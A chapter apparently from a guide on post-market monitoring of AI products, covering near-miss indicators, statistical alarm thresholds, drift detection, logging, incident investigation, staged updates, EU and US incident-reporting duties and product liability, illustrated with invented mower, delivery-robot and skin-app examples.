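A risk assessment depends on assumptions about how people will use the product and how often its AI will fail. The maker can check these assumptions properly only once customers are using the product, and waiting for accidents is a slow way to check them. In the invented mower example, a bad update raised the share of children the detector misses from 1.0% to 4.6%. With 100,000 mowers in use, injuries would rise from about 0.8 to 3.8 per month of mowing, and the maker might take a month or two to notice. The bump stop and the guard prevent injury in 99 of every 100 misses, so misses are far more common than injuries and would rise from about 83 to 383 a month. A maker that could count misses would see the change within days.

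### Signs that come before accidents

Near misses like these are leading indicators, which change before the number of injuries does. They can be hard to count. A mower bumps into trees and garden chairs far more often than into children, so a count of all bumps would hide the extra 300. To count the bumps into children separately, the maker would need a short image clip from before each bump, with the owner's permission, and a reliable way to sort the clips.

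Other indicators are easier to collect, but each can mislead.

| Indicator | What a rise may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback activations | The AI is meeting conditions it can't handle. | A more sensitive monitor raises the number even if the AI has not changed. |
| User overrides | Users are seeing more errors. | The number falls when users stop paying attention. |
| Questions to remote assistants | The AI is uncertain more often. | An overconfident AI asks fewer questions. |
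| Complaints | The product annoys or frightens people. | People don't complain about errors they can't see. |
| Repairs and returns | Sensors are wearing out or getting dirty. | A workshop may replace a part that was not at fault. |

Someone also has to connect the events, as Waymo did only later with its first known school-bus violation.

EU law sets a minimum for handling complaints. If no more specific EU product law applies, the European Commission expects the maker of a consumer product to offer a channel for safety complaints, investigate each one and keep an internal register of complaints, accidents, recalls and corrective measures. The maker must delete personal data from the register within five years. It can keep the technical details for longer, and should, because a pattern may take years to appear.

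### When a rise is more than chance

Suppose a maker of delivery robots expects 10 emergency stops a month across its fleet, and one month there are 18. If stops occur independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 18 or more is

P(X ≥ 18) = 1 − Σ e⁻¹⁰ · 10ᵏ / k!, summed from k = 0 to k = 17,

or about 1.4%. That is unusual enough to investigate. But a maker that checks every month gives chance twelve opportunities a year. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.014)¹², or about 16%. If it applies equally strict thresholds to 20 unrelated indicators, it should expect three or four false alarms a year.

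A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. Raising the alarm threshold from 18 stops a month to 21 lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 2%. But if the true rate doubles to 20 stops a month, the chance of noticing in any one month falls from 70% to 44%. It is usually better to keep the lower threshold and make the first response small, such as having one engineer spend a day reading the logs.

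A monthly threshold can miss a slow increase. A maker that sees 14, 15, 13 and 16 stops over four months never reaches the threshold of 18. But the total is 58 instead of the expected 40, and chance alone would produce a total that high only about 0.4% of the time. To detect such increases, quality engineers often use a cumulative sum, which adds up each month's excess over a reference value and raises an alarm when the running total gets too high.

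Before doing these calculations, the maker has to check how much customers used the product. If the robots drove 60% more hours than planned, the expected number of stops is 16, and 18 or more would occur about a third of the time. The maker should also check whether the stops are independent. If one robot with a loose cable caused nine of them, the fleet as a whole has no unusual problem.

### Tests for drift

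The maker can also look for drift before it causes any stops. One method compares the inputs the AI receives now with those from the tests before sale. The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, does this by sorting inputs into bands:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the share of test inputs in band i and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 70% of the test images were bright, 20% dull and 10% dark, and the shares are now 50%, 25% and 25%. The index is about 0.22. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 mean little change and values above 0.25 mean a large one. The size of the change is more useful here than a significance test, because with millions of images even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

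The maker needs people to check whether a random sample of the AI's outputs is correct, because monitoring the inputs alone can't show whether the AI has become worse. If a camera's images get darker, for example, the model may still handle them well. The AI can also become worse while the inputs stay the same. If a shop shortens its returns period, customers ask its chatbot the same questions as before, but the old answers are now wrong.

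For some products, confirmed results arrive late and in small numbers. The maker of a skin-checking app learns whether a mole was dangerous only after a biopsy. The maker needs about 250 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of noticing that the app's detection rate has fallen from 90% to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If clinics report 20 cases a month, collecting them takes about a year. The maker can get a faster but weaker warning from the inputs, for example the share of pictures taken with phone models that were not in the tests.

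### What to log

To reconstruct an event, an investigator needs a log of the model version and settings, the input, the output and its confidence, the monitor's alarms, the command that reached the motors, and any action by the user. For a software agent, the log should also contain the instructions, each tool the agent used and what the tool returned, because the agent's own summary can't replace these records.

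Most products can't store every camera image. A common compromise is to keep the last 30 seconds in memory and save them when an event such as a hard stop triggers a recording. This saves only events that the product or the user noticed. If a mower's detector misses a child and the mower passes half a metre away, nothing triggers a recording. The maker can partly correct this by also saving clips at random times.

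The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and their providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. That is short for a safety investigation. An injured person may sue years later, and a maker that has deleted its logs may then have no evidence to defend itself.

### From alarm to correction

The maker of the delivery robots first has to contain the danger from the 18 stops, even before anyone knows their cause. It can lower the robots' top speed, keep them out of certain buildings or return to the previous software version. How far it goes should depend mainly on how badly someone could get hurt. If people have fallen over robots that stopped suddenly, a 1.4% chance of coincidence does not justify waiting another month.

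The maker then has to preserve the evidence, which can conflict with containment. A new software version sent to every robot may overwrite the version that caused the stops, along with its logs. The maker should first copy the logs, the model and its settings, and keep at least one affected robot unchanged. Under the EU AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident with high-risk AI must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. In its draft guidance, the European Commission counts software updates, hardware replacements, configuration changes and overwritten training data among such alterations. The draft covers "any change" that could hinder the assessment, so a provider should notify the authorities before sending out an urgent correction.

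Engineers usually start looking for the cause by making a comparison. Suppose one robot in five runs a new software version, and those robots account for 11 of the 18 stops. If the version made no difference, they would account for 11 or more about once in 6,000 times. An engineer who compares dozens of factors, such as buildings, floors and weekdays, will find some coincidences, but few this unlikely. The clips might then show that the new version mistakes reflections on polished floors for obstacles.

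After correcting the fault, the maker has to check that the correction worked and update the risk assessment. Checking takes longer for rare events. If a dangerous event used to happen once a month on average, the maker needs three months without one to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all. The maker should also find out which assumption was wrong and where else it relied on that assumption. For example, a team that never tested polished floors may not have tested glass doors either.

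### Why the internal cause is hard to find

Comparing versions can show that a new model causes the stops, but not which part of the model is responsible. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, examines this problem for robot foundation models, such as the vision-language-action models that follow an owner's instructions. Researchers can often find out which concepts such a model has learned, for example whether it registers a person in view. But an investigator has to find out which internal parts caused a particular accident.

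Ko demonstrates the difficulty with a simulated robot that drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. An incident occurs if it comes within 0.3 metres. Three internal parts determine its acceleration:

acceleration = −2 · h · (1 − s) + 4 · max(0, 1 − v).

Here h is a hazard signal, which is 1 when a person is in view and should make the robot brake. When the suppressor s is 1, it blocks the braking. The robot's speed is v, and the last term is a drive that speeds the robot up whenever v falls below 1 metre per second. Ko built the example so that the suppressor is always on, which makes it the true cause.

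| What the investigator changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The robot gets too close after 1.7 seconds. |
| Turns the suppressor off for a single step | The incident occurs 0.1 seconds later. |
| Turns the suppressor off throughout | The robot slows to 0.5 metres per second and gets too close after 3.3 seconds. |
| Turns the suppressor off throughout and holds the drive at zero | The robot stops in time. |

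An investigator who looked only at the first moment of the single-step test would see full braking and conclude that the repair works. Another who turned the suppressor off throughout would still see the incident happen, because the drive, which did nothing in the original accident, acts as a backup and keeps the robot moving. That investigator might wrongly rule out the suppressor as a cause. Hiding the person from the camera doesn't change the outcome either, because the suppressor already blocks the braking.

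To find the true cause, the investigator has to change the suspected part while keeping possible backups as they were during the accident. Ko grades each cause by its degree of responsibility, 1/k, where k is the smallest number of parts the investigator must change or hold fixed to prevent the failure. The suppressor scores 1/2. With ten backups, it would score 1/11.

Ko argues for the method using a toy example and reports no experiments on real models. The method assumes a simulator that can replay the accident exactly, which requires a log of the robot's starting state, its instruction and any random choices. The search is likely to be harder in a real model, which may have millions of internal parts.

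A maker should test a repair by replaying the whole event, because the product can behave correctly at first and still produce a bad outcome. The maker can also make the product safe without finding the internal cause. For example, an independent distance sensor that cuts the motor's power would have stopped Ko's robot whatever the suppressor and the drive were doing.

### Updates as remedy and hazard

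An update can spread a new fault as quickly as it fixes an old one, as happened before Waymo's school-bus recall. A maker can reduce this risk by testing each new version on all earlier failures as well as new cases, and by running it alongside the old version, without letting it control the product, to see where their decisions differ.

Releasing the update in stages limits the harm from faults that the tests miss, but each stage has to be large enough to reveal them. If the mower's maker sends the bad model to 1% of its 100,000 mowers for a month, it should expect about 4 missed children instead of 1, a difference that is easy to overlook. With 10% of the mowers, it should expect 38 instead of 8, which is unmistakable. At 10%, about 0.4 injuries would be expected that month, compared with 3.8 if every mower had received the update at once.

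The maker should also keep the old version ready and check how many units have installed the new one. A mower stored in a shed without a connection since autumn may still be running the faulty model in spring.

Some updates change a product so much that the law treats it differently. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, refers first to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial modification". Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

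- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

A patch that closes a security hole normally meets neither condition. An update that lets a lawnmower also clear snow from pavements probably meets both. Retraining is harder to classify. If the first risk assessment covered retraining to improve detection, but the retrained model detects fewer children, the maker could argue that it had foreseen the change, and an injured person could answer that it had foreseen only an improvement. A maker can avoid part of that dispute by writing down in advance what retraining may change and which results would stop a release.

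A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period in which injured people can bring claims. A company that substantially modifies a product without the original maker's authorisation or consent, and then sells it, takes on a manufacturer's liability. This could apply to a repair firm that installs its own model in used robots.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. Changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally need a new review. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, test and release them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission.

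The maker of a skin-checking app might plan to retrain it on pictures from new phones, and commit to releasing a new version only if it still detects at least 90% of dangerous moles for every skin tone tested. If the app starts failing because of a popular photo filter that nobody foresaw, the plan doesn't cover the correction, which may need its own review. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the first conformity assessment.

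### Who has to report what, and when

The table lists the latest permitted times. Several of the rules require an immediate report where possible.

| Rules | What the maker must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
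| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Accident that caused a death or serious harm to health | As soon as possible |
| EU medical-device rules | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US medical-device rules | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
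| US order on crashes of automated vehicles, as amended in 2025 | Severe crashes, such as those with a death or an injured pedestrian | 5 days; monthly for some lesser crashes |
| US vehicle recall rules | Safety defect | 5 working days after the maker determines that it exists |
| US consumer product rules | Defect that could create a substantial hazard | 24 hours after obtaining information that reasonably supports this conclusion |

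Under Article 73, the time limit for reporting an incident starts when the provider becomes aware of it or, where applicable, when the deployer (an organisation that uses the AI, such as a hospital) does. The provider may send an incomplete report first. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the draft guidance transfers the provider's duties to the deployer if the provider does not answer within 24 hours. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that some reports will go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. This applies, for example, to a company that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model.

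The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept Article 73's starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 therefore seems to have almost nothing to apply to before December 2027, although the amendments do not state this outright. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

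Under Article 73, makers of medical devices with high-risk AI have to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because the medical-device rules already cover injuries. Article 73 doesn't apply to machinery, and the equivalent machinery rules are still to come. The mower's maker already has to report accidents, though, because the duty to report them in the General Product Safety Regulation also covers consumer products with their own safety laws. If a mower seriously injures a child in Spain, the maker must notify the Spanish authorities through the EU's Safety Business Gateway website, whether or not the AI malfunctioned.

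Most of these duties begin only after someone has been hurt. The Commission describes Article 73 as an early warning system, but it doesn't require near misses to be reported, however serious the possible harm. The US medical-device rules are better in this respect because they include malfunctions that hurt nobody but could if they happened again. The EU medical-device rules go further in another way, by requiring makers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. Makers have to choose their statistical method in advance, so they can't raise the threshold after seeing 18 events where they expected 10.

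### Liability after an obvious malfunction

A maker may also have to pay compensation. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Member states have to write the new rules into national law by the same date. The new directive explicitly includes software and covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

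Proving a defect inside a neural network could be impossible for an ordinary customer. The directive therefore requires courts to presume that a product is defective in any of three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to provide.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

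The maker can rebut each presumption. The directive doesn't define "obvious". A motorised gate that closes on someone standing still in full daylight should qualify. A skin-checking app that misses one melanoma probably wouldn't, since even a good app misses some. Even then, the court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosed evidence. The claimant doesn't need to find the faulty internal part, which Ko shows may be hard even for the maker.

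Courts in most US states accept a similar idea, known as the malfunction doctrine. In an influential formulation by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, a court or jury may infer that a product had a defect without identifying the defect. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and causes other than a defect present at the time of sale must not fully explain it.

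The American rule is usually harder for claimants to use. It permits a court to infer a defect, whereas a European court must presume one until the maker disproves it. An American claimant must also address other explanations, such as poor maintenance, which becomes harder as the product ages. The biggest difference for AI concerns updates. If a gate worked well for three years and injured someone the day after a bad update, the defect did not exist when the owner bought it, so the traditional American inference is hard to apply. Under the EU directive, a maker can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose later if the cause was software or an update within the maker's control, or the maker's failure to supply an update needed for safety.

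### Defective although the AI worked as designed

Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Neither test requires a malfunction, so a court could find a car defective if its pedestrian detector missed 12% of people at night, even if the detector met the 99% specification.

The court has to consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The maker of a pool alarm that misses one drowning child in ten therefore has a weak defence, even if the manual disclosed the 10% miss rate. The manual can influence what buyers expect, but no contract term can exclude or limit the maker's liability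 to the injured person.

A harmful error doesn't automatically make a product defective, because people can't expect perfect safety from every product. The existence of a better model doesn't make it defective on its own either. The maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law has removed this defence. If the product receives updates, the maker must prove this for the whole period in which it controls the product. A weakness that nobody could have discovered in 2027 may be well known by 2029, and a maker that can still send updates then can no longer rely on what was known at the time of sale.

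In the United States, a claimant who argues that a product's design was unsafe usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as adding a second sensor that works in the dark. The maker's own risk assessment can become important evidence. If it shows that the maker rejected the sensor to save $15 per car, the court will want to know how many injuries the maker expected the sensor to prevent.

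Liability could discourage makers from looking for problems, since each near miss they record may help a claimant. Matheson's *European Commission publishes guidelines on General Product Safety Regulation* notes that safety notifications and recalls may inform liability claims. But ignorance is a poor defence under the directive. A maker without records will find it hard to rebut a presumption of defect, and a maker that never noticed its model was dangerous will also have failed to send the update that would have fixed it.
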